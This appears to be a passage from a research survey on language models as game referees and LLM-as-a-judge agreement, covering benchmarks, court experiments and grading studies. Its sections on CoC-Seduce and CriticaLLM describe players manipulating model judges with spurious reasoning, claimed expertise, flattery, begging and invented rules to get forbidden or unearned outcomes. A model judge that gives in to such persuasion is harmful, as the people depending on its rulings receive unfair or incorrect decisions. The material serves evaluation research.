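The opposing view is that people often disagree because they have different experience or values, or because they read an incomplete description differently. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, study language models on questions where people have no consensus, and criticise judge benchmarks that follow the majority and overlook minority views. Suppose one umpire in five has worked at a checkpoint and always rules that forged passes fail, while the others rule that they work. If the majority ruling is the standard, a model that agrees with the former checkpoint workers will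 be marked wrong every time, even though they may be the only umpires who know how guards behave.

Asking the same adjudicators to rule again, after long enough for them to forget their first answers, helps to separate random error from stable differences between them. Two adjudicators who hold identical views but each err at random on one ruling in five agree with each other 68 per cent of the time, and each repeats their own rulings at the same rate. If they repeat their own rulings 95 per cent of the time but still agree with each other only 68 per cent of the time, most of the disagreement reflects stable differences between them.

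A stable difference between adjudicators can still be a mistake, as when a game master has misremembered a rule for years. Whether it is a mistake depends on the kind of decision. If two adjudicators disagree about whether the spy owns a pass, one of them has misread the record, and a study can use a majority vote or a check of the record as its reference. If they disagree about whether a nervous guard would believe her, both rulings may be reasonable, and a majority vote would hide that. Researchers sometimes avoid this problem by leaving such cases out, as Chen and colleagues did with social skills in their Call of Cthulhu benchmark. For a study that includes them, response sets are the better reference because they distinguish an unpopular but acceptable ruling from one that no adjudicator would accept.

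## Studies comparing model and human rulings on actions

In the most direct test, a panel of human adjudicators and a model would rule separately on the same open-ended actions. Such tests are very rare, and none of the studies described here fully qualifies. Some use an answer key or a questionnaire instead of independent human rulings. Others have people and models do a task that only resembles adjudication.

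### Deciding whether an action needs a roll

The largest test of models as referees is CoC-Seduce, a Call of Cthulhu benchmark that Chen and colleagues released in July 2026. It tests whether a player can talk a model out of requiring a dice roll. Each of its 5,376 samples pairs a short description of the situation with a player's statement, and 22 models judged whether the action needed a roll or succeeded automatically.

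In one situation, heavy rain has made the roof tiles of a magistrate's compound slick, and the character wants to jump a wide gap to a teahouse balcony. The player's statement comes in four phrasings, but the danger is the same in all of them, so the right answer is always to call for a roll.

| Phrasing | The player's statement, in short | Average error, 22 models | GPT-5.4's error |
|---|---|---|---|
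| Plain | I take a run and try to jump across | 3.6% | 8.3% |
| Claimed expertise | I'm an imperial scout, so this jump is easy for me | 9.6% | 19.0% |
| Spurious reasoning | The film of rain gives my feet extra grip, so I can jump twice as far | 17.1% | 43.1% |
| Assumed success | I leap across to the balcony | 6.8% | 14.3% |

In each phrasing, 1,152 actions needed a roll. GPT-5.4 let 96 of them (8.3%) succeed without one when the player simply stated the attempt, and 497 (43.1%) when the player added a spurious explanation. Spurious explanations produced the most errors in 17 of the 22 models.

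A model that handles plain statements well may still be easy to persuade. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Instruct missed one roll among the 1,152 plain statements, the best result of any model, but missed 250 when the same actions came with spurious reasoning. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.4 (March 2026) did worse than GPT-5 (August 2025), while GPT-5.5 did better than both. The two models built to reason at length before answering had no advantage, but this is weak evidence about reasoning in general because one of them, DeepSeek-R1, was the oldest model tested.

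Four of the tested models had higher overall error rates than a judge that demanded a roll every time. Such a judge would be wrong on 14.3 per cent of the 5,376 samples, because 4,608 need a roll and 768 describe routine actions that don't. The kappas in the next table were calculated from the published error rates.

| Judge | Overall error | Required rolls waived | Needless rolls demanded | Kappa |
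|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.5% | 2.8% | 0.3% | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.1% | 3.6% | 0.1% | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.2% | 8.4% | 0 | 0.76 |
| Always demands a roll | 14.3% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 14.3% | 16.7% | 0 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.3% | 17.9% | 0 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.5% | 19.2% | 0 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.2% | 21.2% | 0 | 0.52 |

GPT-5 made three more errors than the judge that always demands a roll, but its kappa was 0.59, compared with 0 for that judge. In play, the always-roll judge would make a character roll to walk upstairs, while GPT-5 would sometimes let a player with a good story avoid rolling for a dangerous action.

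Nearly all the errors favoured the player. On average, the models required a needless roll for 0.08 per cent of the routine actions. These actions were designed to contain no obstacle or danger, so the result is little evidence of whether models are too strict about slightly risky actions, and it doesn't show that they are lenient referees in general.

### An answer key that game masters approved

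GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, three of the tested models, wrote the CoC-Seduce samples. Their instructions specified whether each situation had to call for a roll. Human game masters then reviewed every sample. A second reviewer independently reviewed them all, and a third checked a random tenth.

The human reference is an answer key that people approved, so the benchmark has no human score to compare with the models' error rates. GPT-5.4 waived 43 per cent of rolls when given spurious reasoning. A tired game master facing a confident player might waive 5 per cent or 30 per cent, and the gap between model and human would be much larger in the first case.

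The key may also be less certain for some samples than others. On plain statements, the models waived 6.7 per cent of the required rolls in situations Gemini wrote, but only 0.3 per cent in those GPT-5.4 wrote. Plain statements contain no persuasion, so the difference must come mainly from the situations. Gemini's situations may be harder to judge, or the need for a roll may be less obvious in them. Chen and colleagues mention ambiguous scenarios and labels as a possible cause of the errors on plain statements.

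CoC-Seduce includes only situations in which several game masters agreed that the action needed a roll, and it leaves out social skills, on which game masters differ. Both choices make the answer key more reliable, but they also remove the cases on which a model and a human would be most likely to disagree. Suppose game masters would agree on 80 of every 100 actions in an ordinary session. A model that errs on 5 per cent of those 80, and matches a given game master on half of the other 20, would match her on 86 of the 100. CoC-Seduce estimates only the 5 per cent error rate, not the model's agreement with a game master over the whole session.

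The benchmark also depends on how Call of Cthulhu treats a player's arguments. The skill number that the player rolls against already includes the character's expertise, so a player can't skip the roll by claiming to be an expert. In the argument-based wargames described earlier, the referee is supposed to weigh the reasons that players give. A model that accepts a plausible reason may therefore be ruling correctly in those wargames, though it would be breaking the rules of Call of Cthulhu. An implausible reason, such as the claim that rain improves a jumper's grip, should not help the player in either game.

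### Asking players about rejected actions

In a questionnaire, Berlaimont and colleagues asked the nine experienced players who had tried *CriticaLLM* whether its language-model judge's rejections of their actions were legitimate. Six answered "rather yes", two "rather no" and one "no", while none chose an unqualified "yes".

Six of the nine players leaned towards "yes", which Berlaimont and colleagues take as positive feedback on the judge. But the answers are overall impressions, so they don't show what share of the rejections was legitimate. A player whose only rejection was fair could answer "rather yes", and so could a player with nine fair rejections and three absurd ones. The sample is also so small that, if it were a random sample of experienced players, the share of all such players who lean towards "yes" could be anywhere from about 30 to 93 per cent.

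Players are also assessing rulings on their own actions, so they may resent a fair rejection, and they have little reason to complain when the judge allows a forbidden action. Five of the nine said that the system tended not to understand what they intended. Some of the rejections they disliked may therefore have happened because the system misread the action, not because it and the player disagreed about whether the action should be possible.

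In a separate test, the researchers tried to persuade the judge to accept forbidden actions, such as opening a chest from too far away. They tried 11 approaches, including begging, flattery, humour and invented rules, with ten prompts for each approach and 20 runs of each prompt. The judge usually refused. Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) gave in much more often than Gemma 2 (9 billion), so the more powerful model was again not the stricter judge. Both models are now well out of date.

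Six of the nine players still said that the checks were easy or rather easy to get around. This is probably because each scripted prompt tested a single attempt, while a player can reword a rejected action until something works. A test that measures only the first attempt will therefore make a judge seem harder to get around than it is in play.

The system recorded all the prompts from these games, so game masters could still rule on the same actions without seeing the model's decisions. That would turn the survey into a direct comparison of rulings. The comparison would be small, but it would include both the actions the model accepted and those it rejected.

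### Grading teams in cybersecurity exercises

*Assessment in Team Problem-Solving Exercises in Computing Education* (Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues, 2026) compared two models with human instructors in exercises where participants act in free text. Teams spent 90 minutes handling a simulated cyber incident, investigating with simulated tools and emailing colleagues and outside organisations played by the instructors. The data cover 23 teams from two exercises, one for students at a Czech university and one at an event in Estonia.

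Afterwards, two instructors graded each team's emails on whether they were succinct and well organised, whether they suited the audience, and whether the English was correct. They gave each criterion 0 points for "no", 1 for "partially" or 2 for "yes". The instructors settled their differences in one round of discussion, and the agreed scores became the human reference. GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2 graded the same emails on the same criteria.

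The study measures disagreement as the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between two sets of scores, so large differences count for more than small ones.

| Comparison | Error on the 0 to 2 scale |
|---|---|
| One instructor with the other | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.2 with the agreed scores | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o with the agreed scores | 1.10 |
| A judge that always answers "partially" | At most 1.00 |

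The two instructors' scores differed in 10 per cent of cases, never by more than one level. If GPT-5.2's errors were also all one level, an error of 0.71 would mean it gave a different score about half the time. Švábenský and colleagues conclude that the newer model is substantially better but still not close enough to the instructors.

A judge that always answers "partially" (last row of the table) can never be more than one level off, so its error cannot exceed 1.00. GPT-4o's error was higher than that. In one case, a team had sent a stakeholder a curt message ending in a row of exclamation marks. The instructors gave the team 0 on all three criteria, and GPT-4o gave it 2 on all three. GPT-5.2's result is harder to interpret, because a judge that always answered "partially" would also have an error of roughly 0.71 if about half the instructors' scores were "partially".

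The study also reports these errors as 55 per cent of the scale's length for GPT-4o and 35 per cent for GPT-5.2. These percentages are not the share of grades on which the model and the instructors differed.

The models graded how well the teams wrote and did not rule on their open-ended actions. A script used a list of milestones, such as blocking a malicious website, to calculate what the teams had achieved. The instructors came closest to refereeing when they answered the teams' emails as stakeholders, because their replies determined what a team learned next. No model wrote replies to the same emails, so the study provides evidence about rubric grading but little about whether a model could run the exercise.

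### Judges and models on the same court case

Court judges work under much stricter rules than game masters, but experiments with judges, unlike studies of games, compare rulings by professional adjudicators and a model on the same written case.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, and sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, without success.

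The statistic here is the effect of each changed fact on the decision, which can reveal differences that an agreement rate would hide. Suppose a model rules for the defendant whenever precedent favours him, and a judge does so whenever he seems sympathetic. If the four combinations of precedent and sympathy are equally common, the two give the same ruling in half the cases, and kappa is 0. In a set of past cases where the sympathetic defendants were nearly always the ones with precedent on their side, the two would agree almost every time. They would still disagree about an unsympathetic defendant whom precedent favours.

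The same approach would suit refereeing. A researcher could vary the quality of the forged pass and the player's eloquence separately, then see which changes a game master's ruling and which changes a model's. CoC-Seduce varies only the eloquence and tests only models.

Law students in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did, so the model would have looked like a good match if they had been the human reference. The choice of reference group also matters in studies of games, where volunteers are easier to recruit than experienced umpires.

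In an April 2026 lecture, summarised in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described a further experiment, in which human judges and models determined which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The human judges reached inconsistent results and occasionally made factual or legal errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. Low agreement with the judges would therefore be a poor reason to reject a model here. Posner still doubts that consistency makes the models better judges. Law students also apply rules rigidly, and he asked his audience whether they would want students as judges.

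In the court experiments, GPT-4o ignored a sympathetic portrait of the defendant, but in CoC-Seduce, other OpenAI models often accepted a player's bogus explanation. One possible reason for the difference is that the bogus explanation resembles a relevant argument, since a better grip would make a jump safer, while sympathy has no place in the legal rule. The two studies used different models and tasks, so this is only a guess.

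### What a reasonable person would say

Other legal research uses ordinary people as the reference. Many legal rules depend on what a reasonable person would think or do, a question similar to whether a guard would accept a forged pass. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) reports on a study by Christopher Buccafusco, Emily Wenger and Nirav Patel that compared chatbots with people on these questions. The chatbots did well in some areas, but the researchers found what the report calls "worrisome trends".

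*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) compares the answers of individual people and models with a crowd's average answer on legal questions. A typical person's answer was 21 to 23 points from the average. GPT-4.1's was 19.7 points away and Claude Opus 4.1's was 22.9, so both models were about as close to the average as a typical person. GPT-4.1's slightly smaller distance doesn't make it a better judge than a person, since an adjudicator with few idiosyncrasies will be closer to any average.

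This type of result supports using a model as a substitute for one ordinary respondent. *Not ready for the bench* (2025), by contrast, found models' legal interpretations unstable and out of step with human judgements. Hoffman and Arbel argued in 2024 that models need only be good enough at interpreting contracts, not perfect, since they would be cheaper and more consistent than the present system. The 2025 paper questions this argument, which assumes that models are consistent.

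These findings could all be true because the tasks differ. A model might apply an explicit rule consistently but vary in how it interprets a disputed word. Most actions in a role-playing game or wargame involve both kinds of decision, so neither the favourable nor the unfavourable legal results apply to refereeing as a whole.

*Legal Minds, Algorithmic Decisions* (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo the facts of cases before Italy's Constitutional Court and used text embeddings to compare the model's arguments with those of the applicant, the state and the court. The model's arguments were closer to the applicant's than to the court's, which the paper interprets as a sign of progressive bias.

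However, the original statements of facts contained traces of the parties' positions, so the applicant's framing could have influenced the model. The researchers therefore repeated the test with shorter summaries written by people. A game referee faces the same risk on every turn, because the only description of an action usually comes from the player who wants it to succeed.

### Earlier tests with stories and text games

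Researchers also compared models with people in text games and role-play in 2023 and 2024, using models that are now obsolete. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues built SOTOPIA in 2023 to test how well language models handle social situations. Characters with private goals talk to one another, and GPT-4 and human annotators then rate the finished episode on several dimensions, such as whether a character achieved their goal. GPT-4 was a reasonable substitute for the human raters on goal achievement but less reliable on some other dimensions. Unlike a referee's rulings, these ratings cannot change what happens in the episode.

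MACHIAVELLI, which Pan, Chan and colleagues also released in 2023, consists of 134 text adventures in which players choose from listed options. A model labelled the scenes for harmful behaviour such as deception, and its labels were more accurate than those of human annotators. But the games' human writers had already decided the outcome of each choice, so the model had to recognise deception in the text without ruling on whether it worked.

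In other tests, a model predicts how an action will change a game world, which is much closer to the last decision in a ruling. In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024), Wang and colleagues found GPT-4 unreliable at this, especially when an action had effects beyond the obvious ones. The correct answers came from the games' code, which makes errors easy to count but limits the test to actions that a programmer anticipated. It can't cover open-ended outcomes such as what a guard writes in his log after seeing a suspicious pass.

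### Comparing players is a different question

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts with three OpenAI models in a wargame. The study has a large human sample and a realistic scenario, but it compares the experts and models as players rather than as referees.

The experts formed 48 teams that advised the US president during a fictional crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. They chose from 21 actions over two moves. The models received the same briefing and simulated teams choosing from the same options. GPT-3.5's teams showed no statistically significant difference from the expert teams in how often they chose 16 of the 21 actions. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o.

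Lamparth and colleagues' wargame needed no adjudicator to decide whether actions succeeded, because the researchers had fixed the consequences in advance. In the first move, teams recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, whatever they had recommended, they learned that the president had used the weapon and that a misfire had caused casualties among the Chinese maritime militia. The researchers also randomly assigned each team a scenario in which China wanted either to escalate the crisis or to keep the status quo. Because a team's first choices affected neither the briefing nor the options for its second move, the researchers could compare choices directly.

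A model can choose actions much as expert players do and still judge them poorly. For example, it might order a blockade as often as the experts do but greatly overestimate how well blockades work. Conversely, an umpire who would never order a blockade may still judge one well. To test the model's judgment with the same material, a researcher would have to give the teams' plans to the model and to human umpires and ask both how China would respond.

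Hogan and Brennen contrast such fixed menus with the free-text moves in Snow Globe, whose control role, the referee, does rule on outcomes. They checked its realism by simulating a dispute between two countries 20 times for each combination of leaders. War broke out once with two doves, four times with a dove and a hawk, and 14 times with two hawks. These results are plausible, but the models playing the leaders also wrote different plans in each combination, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the referee's judgement and how much from the players' aggression. There were also no human rulings for comparison. Epstein's replay of 378 recorded actions isolates the referee's part, but it had no human panel either.

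### Why direct comparisons are so rare

The table sets out what each of the main studies would need for a direct comparison between human and model referees.

| Study | What the model decided | What the humans contributed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Whether an action needs a roll | Approval of an answer key | Independent human rulings, and contested cases |
| Berlaimont and colleagues | Whether an action is valid | Overall impressions of nine players | A human ruling on each action |
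| Švábenský and colleagues | How well a team wrote | Scores from two instructors | Rulings on what the actions achieved |
| Posner and Saran | The result of an appeal | Decisions by 31 judges | Game actions, and more than one case |
| Lamparth and colleagues | What a team would do | The choices of 48 teams | A referee |
| Hogan and Brennen | What follows from the players' plans | Nothing | Any human rulings |

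Chen and colleagues also note that few benchmarks test models as adjudicators in games where players can describe any action they like. One reason is that ordinary play seldom produces two people's rulings on the same action. Researchers have to collect the extra rulings separately, and experienced umpires' time is expensive.

Adjudicators may also dislike having their rulings compared. *The Judge Variable* (2025) says that giving several court judges the same case in a controlled setting has proved impractical, because judges tend to take offence at the suggestion that their rulings are inconsistent or subjective. The war crimes experiment, which had 31 judges, shows that it can be done on a small scale.

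*The Judge Variable* proposes training a separate model on each judge's past decisions, then comparing the models' answers to the same case. For games, this would require a long record of each game master's rulings. It would also assume that a model can reproduce how a particular person rules, which is what a comparison of model and human rulings is meant to test.

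## Agreement rates of language-model judges in other tasks

Researchers have rarely compared model and human rulings on actions directly, but they have compared model judges with people on many other tasks, mostly grading text. In the best-known result, a strong model agreed with people more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. That figure depends heavily on which comparisons are included.

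### Where the figure of 80 per cent comes from

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from role-play to mathematics. The researchers collected answers from six chatbots of very uneven quality. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, read pairs of answers to the same question and picked the better one or called a tie. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time, and the researchers counted contradictory verdicts as ties.

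| Answers to the first part of each question | All votes | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| Random verdicts | 33% | 50% |

The widely quoted figure is in the right-hand column, which leaves out ties. That reduces the comparisons between GPT-4 and a person by about a third, from 1,343 to 859. The published percentages imply that in the other 484, where at least one side called a tie, both did so only about a third of the time. GPT-4 and people therefore agreed well on which answer was better when both had a clear preference, but poorly on which pairs were too close to call. This poor agreement matters in a game because players most need an umpire for close calls.

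Dropping ties also makes weak judges look better. Zheng and colleagues ran the same comparison on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous answers to their own questions. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with the visitors on 64 per cent of votes and the older GPT-3.5 on 54 per cent. Without ties, the rates were 87 and 83 per cent. The gap shrank from 10 points to 4 because GPT-3.5 gave fewer clear verdicts than GPT-4, and the second measure counts only clear verdicts.

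Agreement also depends on which pairs are judged. Even with ties excluded, agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from 70 per cent for chatbots of similar quality to nearly 100 per cent for the most unequal ones. A judge that agrees with people on 70 per cent of close pairs and 98 per cent of lopsided ones would score 84 per cent on a test with equal numbers of each, and 92 per cent if four pairs in five were lopsided.

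Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4's verdict and explanation to people who had voted differently. These people called the verdict reasonable in 75 per cent of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34 per cent. The explanations may have covered things they had missed, or may have persuaded them by being fluent. Either way, many pairs of answers seem to have had more than one acceptable verdict, which response sets are meant to capture.

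### Ties and chance in the newer results

*Reliability without Validity* repeated the MT-Bench comparison with 21 judges, some released as late as March 2026. Exact match with the human labels was between 0.79 and 0.85, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement. It describes the labels as three balanced categories (first answer, second answer and tie), puts chance agreement at about one third, and concludes that 85 per cent agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48.

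The kappa formula doesn't give that result:

$$\frac{0.85 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} \approx 0.78$$

With two balanced categories, chance agreement would be one half and kappa would be 0.70, which is still far above 0.48.

Ties help explain why exact match is 0.85 but kappa is only 0.48. Exact match excludes every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa evidently includes them, since the paper calculates it for three categories. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.48 implies observed agreement of about 0.65 over all comparisons. By this estimate, including ties lowers agreement by 20 points, from 0.85 to 0.65, and correcting for chance lowers it by another 17, to 0.48. The exact split depends on how often each judge called a tie.

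RewardBench, another benchmark in the same paper, supports this reading. Each of its pairs has one answer marked as better, so there are no human ties, and the researchers randomised the order of the answers. Chance agreement should therefore be close to one half. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had an exact match of 0.956, for which the formula gives a kappa of 0.91, compared with the 0.90 reported in the paper.

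The estimate of 0.65 is close to the 66 per cent agreement that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 in 2023 when they counted ties. Their human voters agreed with one another at similar rates, 63 per cent on the first part of each question and 67 per cent on the second. With chance agreement at one third, those rates correspond to kappas of roughly 0.45 and 0.50. A kappa of 0.48 on MT-Bench is therefore better than it sounds, because people agreed with one another about as much. Human disagreement also leaves newer models little room to improve their scores on this test.

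### Rankings that change with the benchmark

The 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* rank very differently across its three benchmarks. The table gives kappa for six of the judges, with the rank in brackets.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 (1) | 0.84 (2) | 0.90 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 (2) | 0.88 (1) | 0.88 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 (3) | 0.55 (13) | 0.83 (12) |
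| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 (5) | 0.28 (20) | 0.77 (17) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.43 (17) | 0.72 (5) | 0.83 (10) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.38 (21) | 0.37 (16) | 0.80 (15) |

Some of this movement in rank is noise. Judges with adjacent ranks on MT-Bench differ in kappa by less than 0.01 on average, while the standard error of a single kappa is about 0.015, so many of the ranks are close to arbitrary. But the difference between Llama's 0.28 and Claude's 0.88 on JudgeBench is far too large to be noise.

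Kappa measures agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench but accuracy on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Llama 3.3 70B predicted human preferences about as well as much newer models did, but it was poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

A referee needs both abilities, because only some rulings have a correct answer. A good result on one kind of benchmark is weak evidence of how well a model makes the other kind of decision. These results may understate what the newer models can do, because the researchers switched off or limited built-in reasoning in the models that have it.

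### Medicine

Two reviews from 2026 collect results from healthcare, where model judges grade texts such as clinical summaries and answers to patients. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 134 studies. It compares kappas between a model and human experts for ten of them, with a median of 0.78 and a range of 0.59 to 0.88. In 13 studies that reported raw agreement, the median was 0.83.

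The median raw agreement is about the same as on MT-Bench, but the median kappa is higher than any judge's kappa there. Both medians combine very different tasks. GPT-4o reached 0.88 when judging the quality of medical images and did worse on mental health prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when checking medical concepts, but only 0.24 when the researchers had altered the concepts.

The definition of agreement can matter as much as the task. In one study in the review, a judge's verdict matched at least one expert in 83 per cent of cases but the majority in only 51 per cent. Matching at least one expert is very easy. If three experts each independently answered yes to 70 per cent of items, a judge that always answered no would match at least one expert on 66 per cent of items and the majority on 22 per cent.

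*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) groups results from 49 studies by type of task. Agreement was 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation, 0.64 to 0.79 for semi-structured assessments and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. These ranges seem to mix different statistics, so the order of the task types is more informative than the values.

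On the complex tasks, physicians disagreed with one another about as much as with the models. In MedHELM, a set of medical tests, the intraclass correlation was 0.47 between clinicians and a panel of models, and 0.43 between clinicians. The low figures for complex reasoning may therefore reflect questions to which physicians have no agreed answer, and they don't show that models are worse judges than physicians.

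### Breaches of a written rule

The judge in *EUDAIMONIA* decides whether a chatbot's response breaks a written rule, such as one against flattery or pretending to be human. This is probably the closest parallel to a yes-or-no ruling on whether a player's action follows a rulebook. In two separate checks, pairs of people and three model judges judged the same responses.

| Kappa | 90 responses | 180 other responses |
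|---|---|---|
| Two people with each other | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with people | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with people | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 with people | 0.60 | 0.44 |

In the smaller check, Claude and Gemini agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another. All three models did worse in the larger check, but the samples are too small to show whether the difference is real.

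Claude also had an advantage because the researchers revised the wording of the rules until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading. Another model may read the same wording differently. GPT-5.4 was stricter than Claude on every chatbot tested, so its low kappa could come partly from a different threshold for what counts as a breach. Wording developed with GPT-5.4 might have narrowed the gap.

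Pairs of model judges gave the same verdict on 74 to 86 per cent of individual responses, but they ranked the chatbots almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.96. Because the disagreements largely average out, a benchmark can give a dependable ranking even if many of its individual verdicts depend on the judge. Averaging does not help a player whose action fails, because that outcome depends on a single ruling.

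### Grading law exams

Legal exam answers are long, open-ended arguments, and experts often grade them very differently. In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini graded 45 answers to German law problems using a rubric with ten criteria. Three people from a pool of five also graded each answer, without seeing one another's grades or knowing who had written it. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the average human score, and agreement on whether an answer passed had a kappa of 0.60. The model's typical error was 10.8 points out of 100, but its average score across all answers was almost the same as the human average.

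Nagl and colleagues conclude that the model falls within the range of human disagreement, which was wide. The highest and lowest of the three human scores differed by an average of 23.9 points, or 5.2 grade points on the German scale of 0 to 18. The researchers consider this in line with an earlier study in which 23 graders marked the same exams and the average range was 6.47 grade points.

However, the range of grades tends to grow with the number of graders. If grades are roughly normally distributed, an average range of 5.2 among three graders implies a standard deviation of about 3.1 points, while 6.47 among 23 graders implies about 1.7. The reviewers in BenGER therefore seem to have disagreed nearly twice as much as those in the earlier study, although the exams were different. Greater disagreement among human graders makes it easier for a model's grade to fall within their range.

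BenGER also applied Calderon and colleagues' replacement test, described earlier, with a margin of 0.15. On human-written answers, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each passed against three of the five reviewers, which is enough to pass overall. Four other models failed. But the 95 per cent interval for the share of reviewers against whom GPT-5.4-mini passed runs from 0.15 to 0.95, so its result is compatible with anything from clear failure to near-complete success.

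The researchers also compared the model and the reviewers with the person who wrote each problem. GPT-5.4-mini passed against three of the five reviewers on human-written answers but against none on model-written ones. This difference could matter for refereeing too, because people write the actions in most games, while models write them in simulations such as Concordia.

### When judges agree with one another and not with people

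Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* that model judges can agree with one another much more than they agree with people. GPT-5.4 analysed freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights under three different prompts. Three senior law students and three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) then rated its analyses of 22 cases. The raters had the court's own reasoning for comparison, and recorded whether each of four legal steps was present, how thorough each step was, and how concise the analysis was.

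The model judges were consistent with one another but agreed only weakly with the students. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for human evaluation.

The average scores alone would not have shown this problem, because both groups ranked the three prompts in the same order. The students gave the prompts 3.95, 4.45 and 4.22 out of 5 for thoroughness, and the models gave them 3.61, 4.13 and 4.00.

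Most scores were near the top of the scale, which makes a high agreement coefficient harder to reach. That can't fully explain why the model judges agreed only weakly with the students, because the models rated the same analyses and still agreed with one another. The models may share a view of thorough legal writing that the students don't. A panel of models would not correct a shared error of this kind, and its agreement could make a wrong ruling look well supported.

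Human disagreement doesn't explain every poor result either. Tiwari's nine annotators, mentioned earlier, agreed so closely that a perfect judge could have reached a correlation of nearly 1 with their average score, but the two models in that study reached only 0.28 and 0.34. Both models are old, and small enough to run on an ordinary desktop computer, so the result is a reason for caution about using such models as judges but weak evidence about current leading models.

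### Why published rates may run high

Easy items and discarded ties raise agreement, as the MT-Bench results show. The people who build a judge also often test it. The *EUDAIMONIA* researchers fitted their rules to the judge's verdicts, and Nagl and colleagues developed their rubric and judge prompt together. This is a sensible way to build a judge, but the resulting agreement rates apply to a judge and instructions adjusted to fit each other. A wargame designer who gives the same model a new rulebook should expect lower agreement.

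Reporting the best of several judge prompts overstates agreement, especially when the sample is small. On 45 items with about as many passes as failures, an observed kappa of 0.60 has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.37 to 0.83. If a team tested five prompts, each with a true kappa of 0.60, on 45 items and reported the best result, the reported kappa would average about 0.74, assuming independent errors. Using the same 45 items for every prompt would reduce the inflation but not remove it, so the chosen prompt needs to be retested on new items.

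Many studies compare their judges with few people or none. Of the 49 healthcare studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed, 13 used no human evaluators, and the others used a median of three. The median kappa of 0.78 in the other healthcare review comes from ten of its 134 studies. Researchers whose judge agreed poorly with people may be less likely to publish a kappa, so the typical judge's kappa in that field could be below 0.78.

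### From grades to rulings

None of these studies tested a referee, so their results apply to games only by analogy. The analogy is strongest for decisions that check an action against a written rule, such as whether the action is valid or needs a roll. For these decisions, the *EUDAIMONIA* kappas of 0.44 to 0.72 are a reasonable first guess at how well a model would match a human adjudicator. The guess is rough because models' scores against the answer key in Chen and colleagues' Call of Cthulhu benchmark ranged from 0.52 to 0.91.

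None of the graders had to rule on odds or consequences, so the studies offer much less guidance on these. The medical and legal results suggest that human adjudicators will often disagree about such questions. If they do, a low agreement rate between model and human would be hard to interpret without knowing how often humans agree with each other on the same actions.

Players also have a reason to influence the referee, whereas most of the graded texts were not written to sway a judge. Agreement measured on such texts would not reveal the susceptibility to spurious reasoning that Chen and colleagues found.

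Grading benchmarks are also a poor way to choose a model to referee a game. GPT-5.4 ranked above DeepSeek V3.2 on both JudgeBench and RewardBench but made about seven times as many errors in the Call of Cthulhu benchmark. The studies may have run the models with different settings, which could explain part of the reversal.

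## Biases toward position, length, style and a model's own text

A language-model judge's verdict can depend on things that should not affect it, such as the order of the answers, their length and appearance, and which model wrote them. Order, length and polish also influence people, so these biases lower a judge's agreement with human adjudicators only where the humans don't share them. Nearly all measurements of these biases come from judges that compare two texts, not from referees.

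### Position

The standard test for position bias is to show a judge the same two answers twice, in opposite orders. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes. The net preference is how far the share of verdicts for the answer shown first is from one half.

How often a judge changes its verdict when the answers are swapped can differ a lot from its net preference for one slot. Suppose two judges each change their verdict on 20 of 100 pairs. One of them picks whichever answer comes first in all 20. The first slot then wins 120 of its 200 verdicts, once in each stable pair and twice in each unstable one, for a net preference of 0.10 above an even split. The other judge picks the first slot both times in ten of the unstable pairs and the second slot both times in the other ten, so its net preference is 0.

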